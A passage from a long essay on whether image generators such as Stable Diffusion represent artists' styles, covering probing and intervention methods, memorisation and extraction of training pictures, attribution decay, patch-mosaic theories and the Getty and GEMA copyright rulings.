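Control tasks also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a high control score can come only from the probe. One method it tested scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags, although the paper's other results suggested that the method was not especially prone to memorising.

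Activations that make it easy to identify each word also make random tags easy to learn. Hewitt and Liang had seen a sign of this in ELMo, whose first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because each word was easier to identify from the first layer.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, presents them as the check on probes. The best controls target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will let it solve a task. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes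 beat it. A probe for Goya would need a similar control for technique, since Frochte found that when a prompt asked for an etching, the image counted as a Goya even if the prompt didn't name him.

### Does the network use it?

A probe can extract information that the network doesn't use. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher has to intervene. Harding's test is to reduce the information the activations carry about one property, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way.

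A language model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If removing the information about singular and plural makes the two equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was", the removal has changed something other than number. Likewise, when an image model paints a capybara in the style of Van Gogh, removing the information about Van Gogh should leave a recognisable capybara without his brushwork. A ruined picture would show only that the activations mattered for something.

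Changing a state to a specific alternative is more convincing evidence of representation than damaging it. Yetman's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, with no information about the board or the rules. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a probe to read from its activations whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. They then added a vector to the activations to flip one square from one player to the other, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

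An intervention that has no effect does not prove that the network doesn't use the targeted information, because the network may have a backup or the intervention may not have removed the information. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) studied the common practice of deleting the one direction in the activations that a probe relies on. Suppose the activations contain the same fact twice, as $h=(y,y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves $(0,y)$. The old probe fails, but a newly trained one recovers $y$ from the second copy.

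Jiang found that deleting a probe's direction from a real network can lower the network's accuracy without removing the information the probe reads. In a network that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, the deletion lowered accuracy by almost a third, yet a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The drop therefore didn't show that the network depended on that information. Jiang then deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could do better than chance. This lowered the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71 and 89 per cent, while deleting the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 3 per cent. Deleting a single direction had lowered one of these models' accuracy on one task by only 0.02 per cent.

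Positive results can be wrong as well. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as if a feature had changed, but acted through a normally dormant pathway. More generally, researchers have to decide which activation patterns correspond to which variables in their explanation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. An intervention is therefore informative only if the researcher limits the mapping, usually to a linear one, and that limit is an assumption about how networks encode information.

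### Does one resource serve many contexts?

Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, and Yetman thinks they therefore miss much of what a representation explains. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from the station to a shopping centre, but also how she gets between any other two places in the city. A representation of Van Gogh's style should likewise work whether the network is generating a capybara, a lighthouse or a portrait.

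A researcher could test whether a network has a single representation of Van Gogh's style by finding the change in activations that adds the style to landscapes, then applying the same change to portraits. If the change doesn't add the style to portraits, the network may have several separate mechanisms that we group under his name.

A network can produce a wide range of good pictures in a style without representing that style, because many narrow mechanisms can together produce that range. Shea, in a reply to critics of his book, discusses a frog with no working brain that can still wipe irritants off many parts of its body. If the frog has a separate reflex for each place, it can do this without representing where the irritant is. Similarly, a generator could have one mechanism for Van Gogh's wheat fields and another for his faces, and its pictures might look the same as those of a generator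 with a single mechanism for both.

A single resource can also be too crude to count as representing a concept. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school by taking every right turn. The rule works from many starting points, but fails if a road is closed or she is in another city. Similarly, "thick paint and a lot of yellow" could pass for Van Gogh with many subjects. Yetman concedes that no single number of contexts is enough in every case, and that the number needed depends on what one wants to explain. This makes Harding's narrower claims easier to test, but less interesting to anyone who wants to know whether a network has a general concept.

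### Can the state be wrong?

Suppose a language model classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. Harding considers the explanation that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, she proposes changing the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, while the results of probes for other properties stay the same. If the model then classifies the sentence as grammatical, it had misrepresented the word.

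A researcher could do the same with a generator that produces a Shishkin when asked for a Levitan. But if moving the activations towards Levitan improves the picture, the researcher may have supplied information the network lacked rather than corrected an error. Harding separates these cases by requiring that the activations carry information about the property across many inputs before the activations for any one input can count as wrong.

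Error also requires a standard, which Shea finds in what he calls task functions. These are outcomes that a system produces robustly and that evolution, learning or a similar process has stabilised. Training rewards a diffusion model for correctly predicting the noise in captioned pictures. Suppose that many of the captions attribute a forger's work to Corot. A network that imitates the forger when prompted for a Corot does what its training rewarded, but it gets Corot's style wrong. Harding notes that philosophers disagree about whether a state misrepresents when the system has not malfunctioned and the fault lies in its environment.

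Yetman would drop this criterion. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and one who uses only the highways will do well with a map that gets everything else wrong. So success doesn't depend only on whether the representation is correct. This is a good reason not to infer errors inside a network from bad pictures alone, but a weaker reason to give up the criterion, because a map with the wrong streets is inaccurate even if the driver never uses them.

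Yetman's account is also hard to apply to generators because it covers only states that are supposed to fit the world. During generation, a state that leads to curling strokes works more like an instruction than a report, and an instruction can't be false. The generator's link between the name "Van Gogh" and a certain look can be false, though, and that link persists from one picture to the next.

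### Weights and activations, local and distributed

The tests above are mostly run on activations, and Harding takes the representation to be a pattern of activations across many inputs. She points out that a single vector carries no mutual information by itself, because something that never varies can't reduce uncertainty about anything. The same reasoning applies to weights, which don't change with the prompt, so no probe could be used to identify from them which painter the user asked for.

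Representing Van Gogh's style in the weights must therefore be a disposition, a standing ability to enter the right states whenever a prompt requires them. A French speaker has such an ability even while asleep, whereas a French sentence running through her mind is a present state. Shea leaves standing beliefs out of his theory and says it's unclear whether anything in the brain is their vehicle.

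Researchers can still test for a concept in the weights. One way is to alter some of the weights and see whether the network loses Van Gogh's style for every subject while keeping its other abilities. Another is to compare many networks, only some of which were trained on his paintings. The weights vary across these networks, so they can carry information about what each one learned.

A representation in weights or activations can be local or distributed. In a local representation, each concept has its own unit. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts one-hot vectors, which are local, with distributed representations. In a distributed representation, each concept is a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Three units that can be on or off can represent only three styles in a local scheme, but they can form eight patterns.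 If Van Gogh is on-on-off and Seurat is off-on-on, switching off the middle unit disturbs both. Harding therefore insists on checking that an intervention has left other properties unchanged.

A distributed code doesn't show that a network represents a general concept. Yetman cites work by Henighan and colleagues showing that large models can also store individual training examples in overlapping patterns. A network could, for example, store a memorized copy of *The Starry Night* across thousands of weights.

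### Four hard cases

Three imaginary systems and a real one show what the criteria rule out. The imaginary ones are a table that pairs every possible prompt with a stored picture, a compressed archive of all Van Gogh's paintings, and a camera filter that redraws any photograph in thick, swirling strokes. The real one is BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs, which produced pictures that look like paintings after Janik randomly altered its weights (*Aesthetics and neural network image representations*, 2021).

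| System | Information about the style | Used to produce the style | Shared across subjects | Can be wrong about the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of pictures | Yes, in the pictures | No | No | No |
| Compressed archive | Yes | Only to restore stored paintings | Partly, if the paintings share a code | Only if they share a code |
| Camera filter | Not in any state that varies | Its settings produce the look | Yes | Only if someone fitted it to Van Gogh's work |
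| Altered BigGAN | No | Its weights produce the look | Yes, for some subjects | No |

A program that looked up every prompt in a table of suitable pictures would satisfy any user. A probe could find Van Gogh's style in the pictures it retrieves, but the program only matches the prompt to a row. Deleting the row for a capybara in Van Gogh's style would not affect the picture of a lighthouse in his style, and no single change would affect every Van Gogh picture. If a row held the wrong picture, the error would affect only that prompt.

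A smaller table would fail on the cases it left out. Yetman compares it to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and is no help with 13 × 12. Researchers have tested whether networks fail in this way. Othello-GPT, trained on games that left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time in a test that included them. Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 pairs of colour codes and names, then asked it to name other colours. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When they rotated all the codes, so that each colour had an unfamiliar code but the relations between colours stayed the same, the figure was 36 per cent, against 13 per cent for randomly shuffled codes. A stored list of familiar pairs can't easily explain the model's results with the rotated codes.

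Yetman argues that even if the network looks up the nearest match instead of an exact one, it has to group inputs by features they share, and that those groups are themselves representations of features. A program that gave every prompt containing "Van Gogh" the same brushwork would already be doing much more than looking up pictures in a table.

The archive is a less clear case. If it compresses each painting separately, it contains Van Gogh's style only in the sense that a collection of his paintings does. But a compressor can save more space by storing what the paintings have in common, such as a set of recurring brushstrokes, and building each painting from that set. Changing one stroke in the set would then change many paintings. Yetman argues that compression is one way a system can form representations, not an alternative to having them. The shared set would be a much better candidate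 for a representation of Van Gogh's style if the decoder could also use it to build a picture of a capybara, which an archive that can only restore the originals never does.

The camera filter has the opposite strengths. It works on any subject, and changing its stroke width changes every picture. But it has only one look, so none of its states varies with the style. Shea discusses Ramsey's example of a rifle, in which pulling the trigger moves the firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the trigger pull adds nothing to the description of the mechanism. The same is true of saying that a filter represents a style if its programmer simply liked thick strokes. If the programmer had repeatedly adjusted the filter to match Van Gogh's paintings, there would be a standard it could fail to meet, and saying that it represents his style would begin to explain its settings.

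BigGAN takes no text prompt. Its input is one of 1,000 categories from ImageNet and 128 random numbers, and according to Janik its training pictures included no human art. He multiplied each of its roughly 55 million weights by a different random factor:

$$\theta=\theta_*\,(1+0.35\,r)$$

Here $\theta_*$ is the trained weight and $r$ is a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight of 0.20 becomes 0.27 if $r$ is 1, and 0.13 if $r$ is −1. Small weights therefore change by small amounts, which Janik thinks helps keep the colours balanced.

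Many of the altered networks turned a seashore, a cup of espresso or a stupa (a Buddhist monument) into something like a painting or sketch. Often a network had its own recognisable look across different subjects. Janik judged this by eye, and notes that the effect worked well only for some categories, mainly buildings, landscapes and certain objects. To show that he hadn't just picked the best results, he printed two subjects for 24 consecutive random settings.

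In another experiment, Janik replaced the weights of one early block of layers with random values. The espresso stayed round and the volcano stayed triangular, but they seemed to be made of quite different materials, so their overall shape must have depended partly on weights outside that block. This is some evidence that a network can represent shape separately from material, though he could find no feature of the telephone that clearly survived.

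An altered BigGAN is much like the camera filter. Its weights give many subjects a consistent look, but that look is an accident of the random numbers and has no painter or movement to misrepresent. Someone could in principle study many altered networks and learn to predict the look from the weights, but no single network uses that information. A painterly picture is therefore poor evidence that a network represents painting. In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, changing the painter's name in the prompt changes the look, so the network has states that vary with style, and researchers can test them.

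## Whether the weights hold styles or copies of pictures

A real generator could work like a mixture of the imaginary table of pictures and the imaginary compressed archive. It could store training pictures, or pieces of them, and recombine them to suit the prompt. Premise 2 would then be false, because the generator would paint new subjects in a named style without having any information about the style that is separable from particular pictures.

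### How much the weights could store

Stable Diffusion's weights are too small to hold copies of all the pictures it learned from. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) reports that versions 1.1 and 1.5 learned from a collection of 2.3 billion pictures with English captions. The image network has about 860 million weights, which take up 3.44 gigabytes at four bytes each. Professor Brox, an expert witness, gave the same file size in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a case before England's High Court of Justice. That leaves about 1.5 bytes for each picture, less than it takes to store two letters of plain text.

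But this is an average, and the weights could hold more about some pictures than others. The first DALL-E compressed a picture to 1,024 codes. Each code came from a list of 8,192 and so takes 13 bits, which makes 1,664 bytes per picture. At that rate, 3.44 gigabytes could hold about 2 million pictures, though that is less than a thousandth of the training set.

The real limit is probably lower. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the legal blog IPKat, cites an estimate by Morris and colleagues that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight, although each weight takes up 32 bits in a file like Stable Diffusion's. If image networks are similar, Stable Diffusion could hold about 230,000 pictures, but only if it stored nothing else.

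So the network can't hold copies of all its training pictures. It could still store some pictures whole, along with fragments that many pictures share and general rules for making pictures. In the Getty case, the two sides agreed on a technical primer which explains that a deep network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual pictures.

### Copies that researchers have extracted

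Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, tested whether Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its training pictures. (Other researchers usually cite the paper under the name of a co-author, Nicholas Carlini.) They measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

$$\ell(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of values that make up each picture, and each value lies between 0 and 1. Identical pictures have a distance of 0. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance from a training picture was at most 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a JPEG of middling quality changes it by about 0.02.

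Nasr and colleagues expected the network to memorise pictures that occurred many times in its training set, so they used the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures as prompts. They generated 500 pictures from each prompt, 175 million in all. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they looked for prompts that gave nearly the same picture at least ten times. Many unrelated pictures seemed similar because they had the same grey background. The researchers therefore divided each picture into 16 tiles and measured the difference between two pictures by the pair of tiles that matched worst.

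They found 94 training pictures that Stable Diffusion copied by this definition, and 109 when they included near-copies that they recognised by eye, or about one for every 3,200 prompts. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because of how the prompts were chosen. But Nasr and colleagues also tried the 10,000 training pictures that were least like any others, and extracted none of them.

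Other networks memorised more. When Nasr and colleagues tested Google's Imagen, which has 2 billion weights, it reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training set. Comparing this result with Stable Diffusion's exaggerates the difference, because the Stable Diffusion test included many less duplicated pictures. But Imagen also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that occurred only once. In a smaller experiment, Nasr and colleagues trained 16 networks on halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, and recovered 1,280 training pictures, or 2.5 per cent of the collection. As one of these networks learned to make better pictures, it also became easier to tell which pictures had been in its training set, so memorisation is not just a fault of bad generators.

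These counts are minimums, because an attack can miss pictures that the network has stored. They also depend on what the attacker has besides the network itself. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier attacks relied on things like known captions, access to the training set, or several networks trained on different parts of it.

Removing duplicates from the training set doesn't completely prevent copying. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training pictures from several later systems, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4. He found that even systems trained without duplicates produced what he calls template verbatims, which reproduce most of a training picture but match it only after part of the picture is masked out. Somepalli (2023) describes a looser kind of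 copying called "reconstructive memory", in which a generator reproduces an object from a training picture without matching it pixel by pixel. A strict distance measure would miss such copies.

Copying whole pictures can't explain how a generator produces a picture of a capybara in Van Gogh's style, since there was presumably no such picture to copy. Of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion, 58 per cent were photographs of a recognisable person and most of the rest were products, logos and posters, so paintings weren't the main things it copied. They also point out that Stable Diffusion can produce a recognisable photograph of Barack Obama that isn't close to any training picture. The information about his face must therefore be separable, to some degree, from each photograph of him.

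Still, memorisation affects which pictures count as evidence about style. Verma and colleagues estimate that the training data contained about 213,000 pictures of Van Gogh's work. He made far fewer paintings, so many of these pictures must be reproductions of the same ones. If a generator produces a starry sky over a village when asked for a Van Gogh, it may be reproducing *The Starry Night*. A capybara in his style would be better evidence that the generator represents the style, because he never painted one.

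### How many pictures a style needs

Verma and colleagues tried to find the imitation threshold, the smallest number of training pictures of an artist's style or a person's face that a generator needs to produce recognisable imitations. If a generator needed hundreds of thousands of pictures to imitate an artist, that might suggest it relied on a large store of the artist's work. The direct way to find the threshold would be to train a generator repeatedly with different numbers of pictures by the same artist, but they estimated that this would cost about $10 million for one artist. They instead compared many artists within three existing versions of Stable Diffusion.

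They chose 400 classical art styles, 400 modern art styles, 400 politicians and 400 celebrities. To count the training pictures of each, they searched the captions for the name and used a classifier to check whether the pictures matched it; on average, only 60 per cent did. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured their similarity to the training pictures, using the CSD score for art and a face-recognition network for people. Finally, they ordered the names by their number of training pictures and used a program to find the first point at which the average similarity jumped.

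| | Threshold in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | Threshold in Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classical art styles | 112 pictures | 185 pictures |
| Modern art styles | 198 pictures | 241 pictures |
| Politicians | 234 pictures | 369 pictures |
| Celebrities | 364 pictures | 527 pictures |

Verma and colleagues summarise the range as 200 to 600 pictures, but several of the figures for art are lower. They also asked an art expert to rate generated pictures in 20 styles, 10 below the threshold and 10 above, and the ratings agreed with the threshold for 19 of the styles.

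The method assumes that artists are interchangeable. It uses artists with 100 training pictures to estimate the result for Van Gogh if he had had only 100. But famous artists also have more imitators, and the text encoder may have learned their names from its own training data. Some obscure artists scored surprisingly well because the captions used another form of their name. Gustav Adolf Mossa had only 19 pictures under his full name, but Verma and colleagues found 15,850 under "Mossa". Frochte found that the CSD score can confuse artists of the same tradition, so the threshold for some artists may be the point at which a generator reproduces their tradition rather than their individual style.

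A larger limitation is that all five prompts Verma and colleagues used for art had the form "A painting in the style of X" and named no subject. A generator could therefore score highly by producing the artist's usual subjects in the usual way. The threshold is evidence about how many pictures it takes to imitate an artist's work, but not about how many it takes to separate the style from what the artist painted.

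Even so, the 112 pictures at the lowest threshold make up only about one 20-millionth of the training set. Their equal share of the weights would be 168 bytes, enough for a sentence or two of text. The network doesn't divide its weights equally, but it seems unlikely to learn brushwork, colour and composition from scratch for each artist. More plausibly, it learns most of this from other pictures and uses the artist's own to connect a name with a particular combination of these features. If so, a generator that was never trained on the artist's work could still contain most of the information needed for the artist's style.

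### Leaving one artist out

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 18 August 2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT studied how removing an artist's work from a model's training set affects the pictures it generates. In one experiment, they trained a model on public-domain art by 744 artists and generated a picture. They then generated the pictures the model would have made if any one of those artists had been left out (Yavuz 2026, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*).

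With an ordinary diffusion model, leaving out an artist's pictures would mean retraining the model for each artist. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes how Dai and Gifford avoided this by using many smaller networks, each trained on a different part of the data, in a design they call a diffusion ensemble. To leave out an artist, they switch off every network that was trained on any of the artist's pictures. Earlier methods relied on estimates of the pictures' influence, but this one doesn't need them because the remaining networks were never trained on those pictures.

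Dai and Gifford call all the alternative versions of a picture its counterfactual universe, and the distance to the most different one its counterfactual radius. Suppose $x(D)$ is the picture that a model trained on the data $D$ makes from a certain starting noise, and $x(D_{-i})$ is the picture it makes from the same noise without item $i$, which can be one training picture or everything by one artist. The radius is then

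$$R=\max_i\; d\big(x(D),\,x(D_{-i})\big)$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures are. A small radius means that no single item made much difference.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and more than 160,000 pictures from seven public collections, which included photographs of faces as well as art. The radius shrank as the training set grew, roughly as an inverse power, $R\approx c\,n^{-a}$, where $n$ is the number of training pictures. With an invented value of 0.25 for $a$, a training set 16 times as large would halve the radius. They call this shrinkage attribution decay. With enough data, they could often remove any one picture, or everything by any one artist, without changing the generated picture.

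The ensemble's design alone might have produced this result, because each picture influences only a few of the small networks. To check, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets and found the same decay. The decay also appeared when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item, when they used text prompts, and when they measured similarity in four different ways. The ensembles' pictures were about as good as those of 24 ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data, although the ensembles did poorly when there was little data.

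Dai concludes that if removing each training item in turn changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the picture to any one of them. That is reasonable, but the picture may still depend on the items together. For example, if the training set contains a hundred copies of a photograph, a generator can reproduce the photograph nearly exactly, and removing one copy will make almost no difference. A small radius is therefore compatible with copying.

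Leaving out a whole artist is a better test, because it removes all the copies listed under that artist's name in the dataset, though it leaves everything that other people made under the artist's influence. Yavuz asked Dai whether a generator could produce something like David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* (1967) if its training set contained none of Hockney's work. Dai called such cases speculative, but thought it possible if the data contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggests, as an illustration, that a picture might still resemble a Picasso after all of Picasso's work is removed, but the study is not known to have tested this.

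The look of a style and its link to the originator's name can thus depend on the originator's works to different degrees. The look can survive without those works if enough other artists share it. A generator could learn El Greco's turbulent clouds from only the pupil's pictures in Hopkins and Riggle's example. But the link between "El Greco" and those clouds has to come from captions or from whatever the text encoder learned. That link can survive too if the pupil's pictures have captions like "in the style of El Greco". If the captions give only the pupil's name, a prompt for an El Greco may produce nothing like one, even though the generator can produce the clouds. This would reconcile attribution decay with the finding of Verma and colleagues that generators fail to imitate artists with few training pictures.

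Attribution decay gives premise 2 some support. Information that survives the removal of any single picture, or of a whole artist's work, doesn't depend on that picture or artist. But a generator that recombined fragments would pass the same test if other artists' pictures contained similar fragments.

### New pictures from old patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out in detail how a network can make new pictures out of fragments. They begin with the puzzle that a diffusion model would only produce copies of its training pictures if it did its training task perfectly.

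The reason lies in the training task, which is to guess the clean picture behind a noisy one. Every clean picture in training comes from a finite set, $x_1, x_2$ and so on, so the guess with the smallest average error is a weighted average of the training pictures:

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t)=\sum_i w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_i\|^2}{2(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)}\right)$$

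The closer a training picture is to the noisy one, the more it counts. For example, a training set might contain two one-pixel pictures, a black one with the value 0 and a white one with the value 1. If the noisy picture has the value 0.7 while there is still a lot of noise ($\bar{\alpha}_t=0.25$), the white picture gets a share of 57 per cent and the black one 43 per cent. With the same value near the end ($\bar{\alpha}_t=0.99$), the white picture gets practically everything. By the last step, the perfect denoiser reproduces a single training picture.

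Real networks usually produce something new, so they must fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, which means the network's guess for each spot depends only on a patch of the noisy picture around it. The second is equivariance, which means the network applies the same rule everywhere, so shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

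The best guess under these two limits has a similar formula, but with patches in place of whole pictures:

$$\hat{x}_0(m)=\sum_{i,m'} w_{i,m'}\,x_i(m')$$

Here $m$ is a spot in the new picture and $m'$ is a spot in training picture $i$. The weight $w_{i,m'}$ is large if the patch around $m$ resembles the patch around $m'$. Each spot can therefore match a different training picture, and a different place within it. The left side of a face might come from one photograph and the right side from another. Neighbouring patches have to fit together because they overlap, but distant ones don't. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

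If a picture had 16 separate patches and each could come from any of 1,000 sources, there would be $10^{48}$ possible mosaics. Neighbouring patches must fit together, which rules out most of these, but the new pictures that remain still far outnumber the training pictures.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on networks that use only convolutions, after adjusting one quantity that sets the size of the patches at each denoising step. The formula predicted the networks' pictures almost pixel by pixel, although nothing in it corresponds to a face or a shirt. They measured the fit by $r^2$, which is 1 if the prediction accounts for all the variation in the pictures. The median was 0.95 for CIFAR-10, 0.94 for both small pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, and 0.96 for faces.

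This is the best evidence for the recombination explanation, and it shows that originality alone doesn't prove a network has general concepts. Its relevance to style is less certain. A mosaic of patches from Van Gogh's paintings would contain his strokes and colours, and its Gram matrices would probably be close to those of his paintings, because Gram matrices ignore where each pattern occurs. But none of those patches shows a capybara. To paint one in his style, the generator would have to build the animal's outline from strokes used for cypresses and wheat fields, and something other than the patches would have to determine where each stroke goes. Patches from photographs of capybaras would show the animal, but with fur instead of brushstrokes.

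The theory fits networks with attention layers less well, as expected, because attention lets each part of a picture draw information from distant parts, which breaks the assumption of locality. Stable Diffusion's U-Net uses attention, including to bring in the prompt, and later diffusion transformers use it throughout. The theory therefore applies least well to generators that respond to an artist's name. These generators plausibly handle fine texture roughly patch by patch and use attention to coordinate the patches.

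Researchers also disagree about where locality comes from. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) cites a paper that has the rival view as its title, *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*. In most pictures, neighbouring pixels have similar values, while distant ones are much less closely related. Any network that learned to remove noise well would therefore rely mostly on nearby pixels, whether or not its design forced it to. If that is the main cause, networks that aren't convolutional should also show patch-like behaviour.

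The theory predicts what a network produces but not how the weights store the information. The formula uses every patch of every training picture at each step. Stable Diffusion can't do that, because the patches of 2.3 billion pictures, like the pictures themselves, wouldn't fit into 3.44 gigabytes. A large network could only approximate the formula, by keeping what many patches have in common. It would resemble the archive with a shared set of brushstrokes, except that it could also build new pictures from them. So at the scale of Stable Diffusion, recombination and representation are more alike than they first seem.

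### What courts have decided about copies in weights

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell University, told MIT that attribution would probably fail for the models that matter, and that courts would have to assess copying in other ways. Two European courts had already ruled, a week apart in November 2025, on whether weights contain copies, and they reached different conclusions.

In the English case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty gave up its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped its claim about generated copies after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. Its remaining claim was that the weights were an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had brought this copy into the country.

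Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its photographs onto computers for training. It didn't argue that the weights contained the photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's argument on 4 November 2025. She accepted that an infringing copy can be intangible, as a file in cloud storage is, but ruled that it must at some point have contained a copy. In an earlier case, a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held a computer game. She found that the weights had never held the photographs and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

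The judgment is weaker evidence about networks than that phrase suggests, because the two sides agreed on the point. Their experts also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of some training pictures, but there was no evidence that it had memorised any of Getty's. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" in a second High Court of Justice ruling on 16 December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

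The German case was about text. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that memorising a text in a language model is itself a reproduction under German copyright law, because the model fixes the work in physical form and people can make it perceptible again. German law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court applied that exception to preparing the training data and not to training the model, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI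 (Regional Court Munich I)*.

The court compared the lyrics with the model's output from simple prompts to establish that the model had memorised them. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* objects that some of the matching passages were short, such as a chorus of 25 words, and that a model that can reproduce a text doesn't necessarily store it in the relevant sense, because memorisation is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes. The length of the passages matters because a model might produce a few ordinary words by chance. The spread over many weights matters less, because if a short prompt reliably produces a long and distinctive text, the information has to come from the weights, however they encode it.

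The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because Getty had no example of a memorised photograph, while GEMA had nine memorised lyrics. Nasr and colleagues used much the same test as the Munich court. They prompted Stable Diffusion with captions and compared the results with the training pictures. By that standard, the model's weights would contain at least the 109 pictures they extracted. The test can't settle whether the weights also contain Van Gogh's style, because it compares the output with an original, and a new picture in his style, such as one of a capybara, has no original.

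## Whether style is separate from subject matter

Researchers can test an image generator even when they have no original to compare its pictures with. According to Premise 1, the model makes new pictures of arbitrary subjects in a named style. If it has a concept of the style, it should apply that style to any subject and leave the subject as the prompt describes it. Researchers can check this by generating a picture for every combination of subject and style from two lists and looking for leakage. Leakage occurs when the name of a style brings in objects that the prompt didn't ask for, or when a subject changes how the style looks.

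For an object $c$, a subject $s$ and an artist $a$, one can measure the first kind of leakage as

$$P(c\mid s,a)-P(c\mid s)$$

which is how much more often the object appears when the prompt names the artist. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 20 of 100 pictures of a subway platform "in the style of Van Gogh" contain a cypress, and that none do without his name. The leakage is then 20 percentage points.

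On some accounts, this is not a mistake about style. Goodman counts some choices of subject as stylistic, so a fondness for cypresses could be part of Van Gogh's style. Premise 1 would still fail, because the user is supposed to choose the subject.

### What the name "Van Gogh" brings with it

Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Starry Night*, measured how often image generators add the best-known features of Van Gogh's paintings to scenes that don't call for them. They gave four open models (FLUX, Qwen-Image, LongCat-Image and Hunyuan) 1,000 prompts that named him and described a neutral scene. Three people checked each picture, and a feature counted if at least two of them saw it. A second test used 358 prompts with more detail and with instructions to preserve the scene and not replace its subject. This test also included two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's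 Nano Banana Pro.

| Unrequested feature | Four open models, plain prompts | Same four models, detailed prompts (average) | GPT-Image-2, detailed prompts | Nano Banana Pro, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swirling sky as in *The Starry Night* | 55% | 20% | 16% | 20% |
| Strong blue and yellow whatever the scene | 52% | 9% | 14% | 15% |
| Thick paint throughout | 26% | 29% | 30% | 32% |
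| Cypresses | 17% | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| At least one of these | – | 53% | 77% | 70% |

The two sets of prompts described different scenes, so the first two columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop in swirling skies and blue-yellow palettes is large enough to suggest that how often the model produces them depends partly on how the user words the prompt. Thick paint didn't become rarer, but it is the most debatable fault on the list. Xing and colleagues count it as a fault because Van Gogh didn't paint that way in every period, but a user who asks for a Van Gogh without naming a period has little reason to complain about it.

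Cypresses are the clearest case of subject matter leaking in with style, because they are objects Van Gogh painted rather than part of how he painted. GPT-Image-2 added them to a third of its pictures in his style and left them out of the rest, so it separates his manner from his subjects some of the time. It also put unrequested calligraphy into 54 per cent of its pictures in the style of Qi Baishi, a Chinese ink painter.

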